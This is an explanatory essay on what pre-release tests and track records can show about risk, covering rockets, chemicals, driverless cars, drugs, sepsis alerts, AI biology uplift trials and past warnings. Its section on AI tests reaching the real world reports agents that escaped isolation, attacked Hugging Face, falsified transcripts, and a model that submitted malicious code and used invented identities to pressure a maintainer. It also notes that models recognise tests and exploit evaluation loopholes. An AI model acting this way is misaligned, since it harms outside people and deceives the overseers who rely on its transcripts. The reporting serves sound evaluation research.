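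The engineers were probably too optimistic about the early flights as well. After 30 years of flying, NASA used what it had learned to estimate what the risk had been at each stage. It estimated that the risk had started at around 1 in 10, and that the Shuttle was by then ten times safer than on its first flight in 1981. The spaceflight news site collectSPACE reported that the programme's manager, John Shannon, said "there was no way to know at the time".

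New rockets generally fail more often on their first flights than risk models predict. Cross and Vesely explain in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that the models usually describe a mature vehicle, after tests and flights have exposed many causes of failure and engineers have removed them. An analyst can correctly add up the failure rates of thousands of parts and still leave out design faults that nobody has found yet. Cross and Vesely propose starting from the flight record of other new rockets, which includes the effects of such faults.

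### Predicting toxicity from chemical structure

People remember famous cases because the prediction was strikingly right or wrong, so a fairer test checks every prediction in a large batch. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the European Commission did this for new chemicals in a joint study that the EPA (1993) published.

European law required companies to submit a basic set of test results before they could sell a new chemical. US law did not, so EPA experts predicted a chemical's properties from its structure, mainly by comparing it with similar, previously tested chemicals. For the study, the experts made such predictions for up to 144 chemicals on which European authorities already held test results, so the predictions could be checked.

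The experts did best at predicting whether a chemical would break down in the environment, where 93% of their predictions agreed with the tests. For acute toxicity to fish, 82% of predictions came within a factor of ten of the measured value. The simplest physical properties were harder to predict, with 68% agreement for solubility in water and 63% for vapour pressure, partly because the experts assumed a pure substance, while the European laboratories often tested a commercial product containing solvents or impurities.

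The results for human health look less impressive when compared with the very crude rule of calling every chemical harmless. The last column below gives the score for that rule.

| Effect | Predictions that agreed with tests | Hazardous chemicals missed | Score for calling everything harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning from a single swallowed dose | 85% | 18 of 21 | 85% |
| Skin allergy | 84% | 19 of 28 | 80% |
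| Skin irritation | 82% | 8 of 22 | 85% |
| Eye irritation | 78% | 13 of 39 | 73% |

Most new chemicals were harmless in these respects, so a high rate of agreement was easy to achieve and is weak evidence that the experts could spot the dangerous ones. The experts did not normally predict these effects, because the EPA concentrated on harm from long-term exposure. But their predictions for repeated doses agreed with the tests for only 57% of the chemicals. They underestimated the toxicity of 29% and overestimated that of 13%, though most of the underestimates were small.

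The experts also missed six chemicals that tests showed could cause mutations, because they had no data on similar chemicals that cause them. Predicting a chemical's effects from its structure relies on comparison with similar chemicals, so it is least reliable for a chemical unlike any already tested.

In some disagreements, the test may have been wrong. The EPA reported a 94% agreement rate for mutations, while the European analysis reported 87%. The difference is mostly due to 12 chemicals that the experts had called hazardous but that tested negative. The EPA argued that the laboratories had used tests known to be insensitive to those types of chemical. The experts also suspected 66 chemicals of causing effects that the basic European tests did not cover, such as cancer and harm to unborn children. The European side called this "a considerable source of disquiet".

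Both sides concluded that predictions were useful for deciding which chemicals to test further, but in the EPA's study the European side rejected them as a replacement for most of the health tests. Regulators have since relied on predictions where they would otherwise know nothing. The Danish EPA (2010) used them to assess 49,292 substances, most of which had no test data on health or environmental effects.

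### Allowing for a flaw in the argument

A forecaster who calculates a tiny risk has usually assumed that the calculation is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to drop that assumption. Let X be the event that the catastrophe happens, and A the event that the argument about its probability is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

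where P(X | A) means the probability of X if A is true. A safety report supplies only P(X | A). Suppose that it puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, that there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and that if it is flawed the risk is one in a thousand. The first term is then about 0.000000001 and the second is 0.001 × 0.001, or 0.000001. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

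The correction hardly matters for larger risks. The same flaw would barely change a stated risk of 10%. The formula also lowers very confident forecasts of benefit. If a drug has a 99.9% chance of saving lives according to an argument, but there is a one in ten chance that the argument is flawed and the drug's chance is only 50%, the overall chance is about 95%.

Nobody can directly measure the chance that a particular argument is flawed, so Ord and colleagues look at how often similar work goes wrong. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Most errors never lead to a retraction, so Ord and colleagues treat this estimate as a lower bound on the share of flawed papers. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful,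 get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in roughly 11% of the statistical results, though many were only rounding or copying errors.

"Probing the Improbable" suggests estimating separately the chances that the underlying theory is adequate, that the model built on it is adequate, and that the calculations are correct. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test, the model was wrong: the designers understood nuclear physics but left out a reaction. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because of its theory, since nobody in his day knew that radioactive decay keeps the planet warm. Long arguments also have more places to go wrong. One safety analysis of a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York, used around 30 steps to put the risk of a planet-destroying accident below 2 in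 a billion per year of operation. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk.

These general rates are only a starting point, because some arguments deserve much more trust than others. The most trustworthy apply well-tested laws under conditions close to those in which scientists tested them, and need to establish only a limit or a direction. The argument that the atmosphere would not ignite met the second condition but only part of the first, so the physicists who made it wanted more experiments. An argument also deserves more trust if someone has checked each step separately, including the last, which is where the argument for the heart drugs failed. Completeness is the hardest condition to check, because nothing in a calculation shows that it omits a reaction or an undiscovered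 design fault. A long record of similar predictions, like the EPA's, can at least indicate how often omissions matter.

A second argument helps most if it does not share the first one's assumptions. For the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, physicists argued first that any tiny black holes it made would evaporate at once. They added that even if they did not, the ones that cosmic rays produce would long ago have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The second argument protects against a mistake in the first. Ord and colleagues praised this approach but still thought that the safety report should not be the final word. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that one of the physicists behind the report spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A number that small is almost irrelevant, because the chance of a mistake in the argument is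 so much larger.

Critics object that this reasoning can inflate any risk, even that of dropping a pencil, because no argument is certain to be sound. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of a way dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so a disaster seems just as likely to follow from not dropping it, and the two possibilities cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that a similar objection to warnings about AI has little force, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim are far from tiny.

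The reply about the pencil works, but the dispute is then about P(X | not A), the risk that remains if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea of this value for the LHC. They calculate that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the machine, and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, P(X | not A) would have to be below 0.15%. They think it overly bold to assume such a low value without a substantive argument.

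That seems too demanding. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, as their own example from Brookhaven shows. The collider there had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that its safety case relied on the Earth's survival so far, which is weaker evidence than it looks because nobody would be alive to observe its destruction. After correcting for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the original limit. If P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe given a flawed argument, were also one in a trillion for a collider, a one in a thousand chance of a flaw would add only one in a quadrillion to the risk. The formula can therefore show that a safety report's tiny risk estimate shouldn't be taken at face value, but anyone who proposes a large one instead has to give a reason to think the catastrophe could happen.

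## What can tests before release show?

A test can reveal something that theory left out, as the Castle Bravo explosion and the heart-drug trial did. But the effect has to be common enough to appear in the number of trials a developer can run, and the trials have to resemble ordinary use. Laboratory tests often don't resemble it closely. A pilot, which puts a product into limited real use, and a staged release, which widens that use step by step, come closer, but they expose the first users to some of the risk.

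### The rule of three

Suppose that a product goes through n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. To find an upper limit on p with 95% confidence, a tester looks for the failure rate at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 3,000 people take a drug in trials and none has liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. For very small n, the approximation is slightly too high. The exact formula gives an upper limit of about 28% for the failure rate of the space shuttle Challenger after its nine successful flights.

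The limit is an upper bound on the failure rate, not an estimate of it, since a product that did not fail in trials may never fail. The limit also holds only for conditions like those of the trials.

### Driverless cars

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the US research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths on US roads for every 100 million miles driven. If each mile counts as one trial, the number of miles without a death needed to show that driverless cars are at least as safe is

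n ≈ 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. A single death along the way would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Even cars whose true fatality rate was a fifth of the human rate would have a 45% chance of at least one death in the first 275 million miles, so good cars could easily fail the test.

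Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes far longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the cars' fatality rate were 20% lower, the fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take roughly 500 years, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers on injuries. They concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone, and recommended adding simulations, pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as data come in. The problem was already familiar in aerospace, and Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, complained that the RAND work ignored research from almost a quarter of a century earlier.

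Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, has since covered almost that distance by carrying passengers. It opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. San Francisco followed two years later and Los Angeles a year after that, and a small service started in Austin in 2024. Waymo (2023) reported two collisions serious enough to report to the police in its first million miles with nobody at the wheel. A million miles could show almost nothing about deaths, because even a record with no deaths would have ruled out only fatality rates above 300 per 100 million miles, about 275 times the human rate.

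By June 2026 the total had reached 271.3 million miles. Waymo calculates that its cars had 0.67 crashes involving an injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Its cars had about 3 crashes causing serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the about 58 that human drivers would have had.

Waymo produced this analysis itself, but outsiders can check much of it. The crash counts come from reports that the federal road safety regulator requires, Waymo publishes the underlying data, and its researchers have described their methods in peer-reviewed journals. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, did its own study of about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had, almost the same as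 Waymo's figure. For all crashes that a person would normally report to the police, the reduction was 68% overall and 35% in San Francisco, while in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human one.

The institute still had to rely on Waymo for the number of miles, because companies must report crashes but not mileage. Waymo's competitors do not disclose their mileage, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates.

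Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to detect a difference in fatal crashes. At the national rate, human drivers would cause only about three deaths over the same distance, so even a much lower number would be hard to distinguish from chance. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo had driven few miles, and covers only cities with little or no snow. It pools all versions of the software since the service began, so it is weaker evidence about the newest version than about the fleet's history.

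Another limit is that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so Waymo can't calculate those drivers' crash rate. It cites an insurance study of 25 million miles in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars of recent model years, so old cars are unlikely to explain the gap.

This is strong evidence about injuries on city streets. But nearly all of it was collected after the first launch, so the 2020 decision to let the public ride had to be based on other evidence. Waymo uses simulations and an internal safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. In one simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Later road data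 are consistent with that result, but they do not show that another company's simulations would be equally reliable.

### From animals to patients

A large test can still mislead if its subjects respond differently from the eventual users. In March 2006 six healthy volunteers in London received TGN1412, an antibody meant to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. The dose was 1/500 of a dose that had proved safe in animals, but within a day all six were critically ill with failing organs, though they survived. Eastwood and colleagues (2010), in *Monoclonal antibody TGN1412 trial failure explained by species differences*, traced the reaction to a type of immune cell. In people, these cells carry the molecule that the antibody switches on. The same cells in the macaques used for the safety tests lack it, so testing more macaques would not have revealed the danger.

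Most drugs that fail in people do so less dramatically. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a US industry group, calculated failure rates with two data firms in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021):

| Stage | Main question | Drugs that failed to advance |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Is it tolerable, and at what dose? | 48% |
| Phase II | Does it seem to work in patients? | 71% |
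| Phase III | Does it work in large trials, and what harm does it do? | 42% |
| Regulatory review | Does the evidence justify approval? | 9% |

Multiplying the success rates gives 0.52 × 0.289 × 0.578 × 0.906, so about 8% of the drugs that entered Phase I reached the market. Almost all the drugs that entered Phase I had already looked promising in laboratory and animal studies. Companies also drop drugs for commercial reasons, so the table somewhat overstates how often the science was wrong. The table also can't show how many dangerous compounds the animal studies kept out of human trials.

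The highest failure rate comes at Phase II, when most drugs first have to show a benefit in patients. The 42% failure rate at Phase III is perhaps more surprising, because these drugs had already appeared to work in people. This is partly because companies take forward the drugs with the best Phase II results, and in small trials some of the best results are partly luck.

### A sepsis alarm that worked on paper

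Epic, a supplier of medical records software, makes a tool that hospitals in the United States have used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool calculates a risk score from a patient's records. One measure of such a score is how often it ranks a random patient who develops sepsis above a random patient who does not. Guessing would achieve 50%, while the tool achieved between 76% and 83%, according to Epic's documents.

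In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. When they compared a patient who had sepsis with one who didn't, the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher risk score 63% of the time. At the alert level they examined, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert for 18% of all patients. Only 12% of those alerts were for patients who had sepsis.

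A different mix of patients may account for some of the gap, but timing seems to matter more. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) found that the tool scored 87% when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. It scored 62% when they counted only predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% when they counted only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. Much of its apparent skill therefore came from records that already reflected a doctor's suspicion of sepsis.

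A developer could have discovered this from its own data before release by evaluating only the predictions that came early enough to help. The internal validation instead measured whether the score correlated with sepsis, but hospitals needed to know whether doctors would learn anything new from it.

### Can AI models help a novice in a laboratory?

AI developers face a similar problem when they test whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The easiest test to run is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks scored the same way for every model. In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Until then, companies had used low scores on biology benchmarks to help rule out this risk, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. High scores meant they could no longer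 do so, but did not show that a beginner with a chatbot could do the laboratory work.

Researchers have run uplift trials, which compare people who have AI models with people who have only the internet. Two trials published in February 2026 used many of the same models and got very different results.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts, who had used the internet but not AI, on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. The design had some weaknesses. Only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between having AI and not having it, and everyone knew which condition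 they were in.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned half to use leading AI models with some safety filters switched off, and the other half to use the internet. The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks, which used harmless materials but resembled steps in making a virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

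The results of these trials probably differ mostly because the participants had different tasks. Answering a question requires information, which the models had, but laboratory work also requires manual skill and the ability to notice when something is going wrong. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The novices may also have used the models badly. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and in Zhang's trial the models alone often did better than novices using them.

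The laboratory result is weaker evidence of safety than it first appears. Hong and colleagues designed the trial assuming success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled all five of the trial's tasks estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a very large effect of those models on untrained people. It does not rule out a moderate effect, and the AI group did get further through the steps of most tasks.

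The trial was still much larger than earlier ones. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two earlier laboratory trials, with 8 and 10 participants. Trials that small could miss almost any effect that wasn't enormous.

The result also corrected some expert opinion. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions that 77 people made before the result was known. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would succeed. Virologists expected 40%, while superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, expected 16%. Of the 65 people who answered a second time after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak and 30 left them unchanged. These responses seem sensible, since the result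 came from one trial of one route to harm.

Large trials are also usually too slow to finish before a release. Four new leading models came out while the laboratory trial was running, and companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether the faster benchmarks can be trusted. It adds that this works only if developers can still tighten a model's safeguards after release, which they can't do once anyone can download the model.

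Trials that fit the release schedule tend to be small. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one that the AI company ran before launching its model Beam. Novices wrote plans with the help of either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection states that the study was not statistically significant and covered a single pathogen. Comparing Beam with a model that people could already use was a good choice, since only additional help would count against the release, but a trial this small could not rule out such help.

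The laboratory result may also become less relevant as equipment changes. In a demonstration from *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of biology tasks that require software skills, an OpenAI model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot carried out successfully. If robots could do more of the manual work, a beginner's clumsiness would be less of an obstacle.

### When AI tests reached the real world

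In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, on hacking exercises. It had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from outside targets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

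Design mistakes made some of the exercises impossible, and many of the agents given these were looking for a way to cheat. METR's investigators think the main aim of the attack was to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. The agents joined in even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. They also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated. This is a serious problem for testing in general, because researchers rely on such transcripts to find out what a system did.

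The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had more than a thousand very long transcripts to examine, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The 700 agents were a small part of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. The incident shows that agents can coordinate an attack that nobody asked for, but it can't be used to estimate how often this would happen in ordinary use.

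Something similar happened later that month at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its incident report, quoted by Willison (2026), lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts at two hacking exercises. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the actions occurred in 10 of the attempts. In one case, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI knows of no resulting harm. Dunton (2026) notes in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* that the models were not on sale in the configurations AISI used. The rate of 10 in 122 is therefore not an estimate for released products.

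One possible excuse for a model's conduct in such a test is that it believes everything around it is simulated. Anthropic found four other incidents in which Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet. Claude's conduct under those instructions is weak evidence of how it would treat a target it knew to be real.

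An AI model may also behave better than usual because it recognises that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues write in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Drug trials do not have this problem, because a drug acts the same way whether or not anyone is studying it.

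An AI agent's ability to recognize tests mainly weakens the evidence from good results. An agent that attacks a real website during a test has shown that it can and sometimes will do so, whatever it believed about the situation, while an agent that behaves well may have done so only because it noticed it was being watched. Other kinds of test are also better at revealing harm than at ruling it out, though a trial with enough participants can rule out a large harm.

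| Test | A claim it can refute | What it can only suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Trials without a failure | The failure rate is above about 3/n | The rate in conditions nobody tried |
| Animal studies | The drug is harmless to that species at that dose | Its effects in people |
| Validation on a developer's own data | The tool can predict the outcome at all | Whether it tells users anything new |
| Benchmark of an AI model | The model lacks the knowledge tested | Whether a novice could use that knowledge |
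| Large randomised trial | The effect on the people tested is very large, or is zero | The effect of newer models or more skilled users |
| Staged release | The product causes common injuries as often as what it replaces | Its effect on deaths, or in new places |
| Test of AI agents | The agents always stay within their instructions | How they behave when they see no sign of a test |

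## How often have early warnings and early promises come true?

Tests before release leave many questions unanswered, so people often argue from track records. Supporters of a new technology cite past scares that were unfounded, while critics cite asbestos, where early warnings proved right. Several researchers have checked whole batches of old warnings or promises. Their estimates of how many came true vary widely, largely because they chose their cases differently.

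### Warnings that came true

The best-known collection of past warnings is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, first published in 2001. It covers 14 hazards, including asbestos, radiation and the CFCs that damaged the ozone layer. Doctors reported the first radiation injuries in 1896, long before most countries had rules on exposure. The agency thinks governments delay partly because prevention has tangible costs that usually come soon, while the costs of doing nothing are spread out and come later.

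The collection can't show how often warnings come true, because all its cases are hazards that turned out to be real. While preparing it, the editors asked industry for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable. The European Environment Agency acknowledged the gap and added a chapter on false alarms to the second volume.

### The 88 alleged false alarms

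That chapter is *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner. It builds on an earlier review, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007). For that review, they searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, looking for cases in which someone had accused a government of regulating a harmless activity. They found 88, most in a handful of books and articles.

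A case counted as a false alarm only if a government had imposed a measure and later science gave at least 67% confidence that the suspected risk did not exist. Four of the 88 cases met both conditions. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and the science was still unsettled for another third.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Real risk | Acid rain, which damaged high-altitude spruce and fir forests in the eastern US |
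| Science unsettled | Long-term use of mobile phones |
| Alarm without regulation | The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism |
| Critics looked at only one of several risks | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk would create another | Nitrites in cured meat, which may lead to cancer but prevent botulism |
| False alarm | The artificial sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people |

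The other three false alarms were the US reluctance to approve food irradiation, a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned, and the vaccination campaign of 1976. That January, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a flu virus similar to the one that killed tens of millions in 1918–19, and one of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. Officials stopped the campaign after about 40 million people had been vaccinated, following reports that the vaccine might cause a rare nerve disease, and the epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner still think Ford's decision may have been reasonable given what scientists knew. Only the saccharin and irradiation cases involved restrictions on a technology, since the vaccination and planting decisions were responses to a virus and a plant disease.

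Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the review called many very uncertain risks "real" although nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, it sometimes treated a disputed statistical association as proof of a cause, or a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as a true value. He suggested this could explain why the reviewers found so few false alarms.

The definition also makes false alarms hard to find. Scientists can rarely establish that something is harmless, so a false alarm may remain in the unsettled group for decades. Because the definition requires that a government acted, it excludes the MMR scare, even though the claim behind it was wrong and led some British parents to refuse the vaccine.

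Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed harms. But their 88 cases, of which 4 were false alarms, are a sample of complaints about regulation, so they don't show how often warnings prove false. A sample of warnings would also include the many that nobody complained about, some of them correct and some forgotten. The review is better evidence about the complaints. Even if Cox is right about some of the classifications, critics of regulation had often called a risk imaginary before the science could support them.

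### The warnings about IVF

In the early 1970s, doctors were trying to fertilise human eggs outside the body and transfer the embryos to the womb, a procedure called in vitro fertilisation (IVF). The bioethicist Leon Kass argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1971 that nobody could rule out serious harm to the resulting children, so doctors had no right to try. The theologian Paul Ramsey made a similar argument the next year. Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund the IVF pioneers Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe, partly because it wanted more studies in monkeys first.

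The first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born healthy in 1978, and more than 10 million others have followed. The wave of severe abnormalities that some critics feared did not occur. But on average, the children have been slightly less healthy than others. In a 2012 study of about 309,000 births in South Australia, Michael Davies and colleagues found birth defects in 8.3% of babies born after fertility treatment of any kind and 5.8% of other babies.

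Much of this difference probably comes from the parents. After the researchers allowed for factors such as the mother's age, standard IVF showed no statistically significant increase in risk, but a variant in which doctors inject a single sperm into the egg still did. Couples with a history of infertility who conceived without treatment also had a higher risk. For years, clinics caused a clearer harm by commonly transferring several embryos at once, which led to many twins and triplets, who are more often born too early.

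Whether the warning came true depends on how one states it. The prediction of frequent, severe abnormalities was wrong, but the claim that doctors could not rule out some additional risk was correct. Kass's moral argument, that parents and doctors may not impose an unknown risk on a child who cannot consent, does not depend on the outcome. Under Hansen and Tickner's rules, the British case would probably not count as a false alarm, because refusing a grant is not regulation.

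### What public projects and regulations cost

Promises about public works are easier to score, because planners write down figures before building starts. Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021), in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, assembled 2,062 public projects and gave detailed results for 1,603 of them, including roads, railways and dams. They compared the forecasts at the time of the decision with the actual construction cost and, where they had data, the actual use in the first year. On the less favourable of their two averages, projects cost 43% more than forecast and delivered 17% less benefit. Railways did worse than roads:

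| Type of project | Actual cost ÷ forecast | Actual benefit ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Dams | 1.96 | 0.89 |
| Railways | 1.40 | 0.66 |
| Roads | 1.24 | 0.96 |

Averaged over all projects, benefits were 83% of the forecast and costs were 143%, so the ratio of benefit to cost was about 58% of the forecast. A project that planners expected to return £2 for every £1 spent would return about £1.16 and still be worth building, but one that they expected to return £1.50 would return only 87p. The errors therefore don't show that the typical project was a mistake, since that also depends on the return planners forecast.

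The measure of benefit is also rough. It is usually the number of users in the first year, which leaves out later growth and effects on non-users. The costs leave out maintenance.

The sample includes only projects that were built and have available records. Governments tend to approve the projects with the best forecasts, and some of those forecasts look good only because they are wrong. So some disappointment would follow even if every planner were honest, just as drugs with lucky results in small trials often fail in larger ones. Still, forecasters of an unfamiliar technology have less experience to draw on than planners of roads and railways did, so there is little reason to expect them to do better.

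Forecasts of what a regulation will cost are more often too high than too low. Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared predicted and actual costs for 28 environmental and safety rules in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000). The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 of the rules and too low for only 3.

When the three economists looked at the cost per unit, for example per tonne of pollution removed, overestimates and underestimates were about equally common for ordinary rules. Forecasts of the total cost were often too high because the rule achieved less than planned, either because some companies did not comply or because there was less pollution to remove than officials had thought. In those cases the forecast of benefits was probably too high as well. High forecasts of total cost therefore don't necessarily show that industry and regulators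 exaggerate the burden of new rules.

Rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits, by contrast had consistently lower unit costs than forecast, partly because companies found cheaper methods that nobody had anticipated. The sample included only rules whose actual costs were later studied, so it may not be typical.

### New medical treatments

Medicine offers a better sample, because researchers can examine all the trials from one source instead of the cases people remember. *A Social Network Analysis of Treatment Discoveries in Cancer* describes a set of 624 large randomised trials with 216,451 patients, which research groups funded by the US National Cancer Institute published between 1955 and 2006. The new treatment won 41% of the comparisons and the established one 59%, according to *When is it rational to participate in a clinical trial?*

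The percentages come from the trial investigators' overall judgements, which took account of side effects as well as survival. When Benjamin Djulbegovic and colleagues pooled the survival data from these trials in 2008, they found that the death rate was about 5% lower with the new treatments. New cancer treatments were therefore slightly more effective on average, but often not by enough to justify their drawbacks.

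Another difficulty is that a treatment can show no clear advantage in a trial either because it is no better or because the trial was too small to tell. *Treatment success in pragmatic randomised controlled trials* (Dent and Raftery, 2011) separated these outcomes when classifying trials funded by a UK programme.

The ethical rules for trials should result in a success rate near 50%. Doctors may assign patients to treatments at random only if they are unsure which is better. *When is it rational to participate in a clinical trial?* cites studies in which fewer than 3% of patients would accept random assignment if one treatment had more than an 80% chance of being superior. So treatments that look clearly better or worse seldom enter these trials.

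The 41% is thus a success rate for treatments that had already passed earlier tests but that experts still disagreed about. It does not apply to new treatments in general, let alone new technologies. Most drugs that enter human testing fail before they reach a trial of this size.

### Did AI make programmers faster?

In early 2025, AI tools were widely expected to speed up programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a METR study, tested this with 16 experienced developers. They listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI.

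The developers expected AI to reduce the time their tasks took by 24%. Economists predicted a 39% reduction and machine learning experts 38%. In fact, the tasks took 19% longer with AI. After finishing the study, the developers still believed that AI had reduced the time by 20%.

The forecasts had some evidence behind them. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI sped up a single task by 55.8%, and trials at three companies in which 4,867 developers completed about 26% more tasks. Becker and colleagues note that the single task was writing a very basic web server, which is unlike most programming. They also warn that developers can complete more "tasks" by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Someone who knows a large, mature project well may gain less from AI than the people in those earlier experiments.

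METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reported signs of a speed-up, although both of the new intervals include zero:

| Start of experiment | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| August 2025 | 10 from the first study | −18% | −38% to +9% |
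| August 2025 | 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

By then many developers did not want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do unaided. One developer avoided submitting any task that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helped most, and METR thinks the true speed-up is likely larger than the one it measured. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

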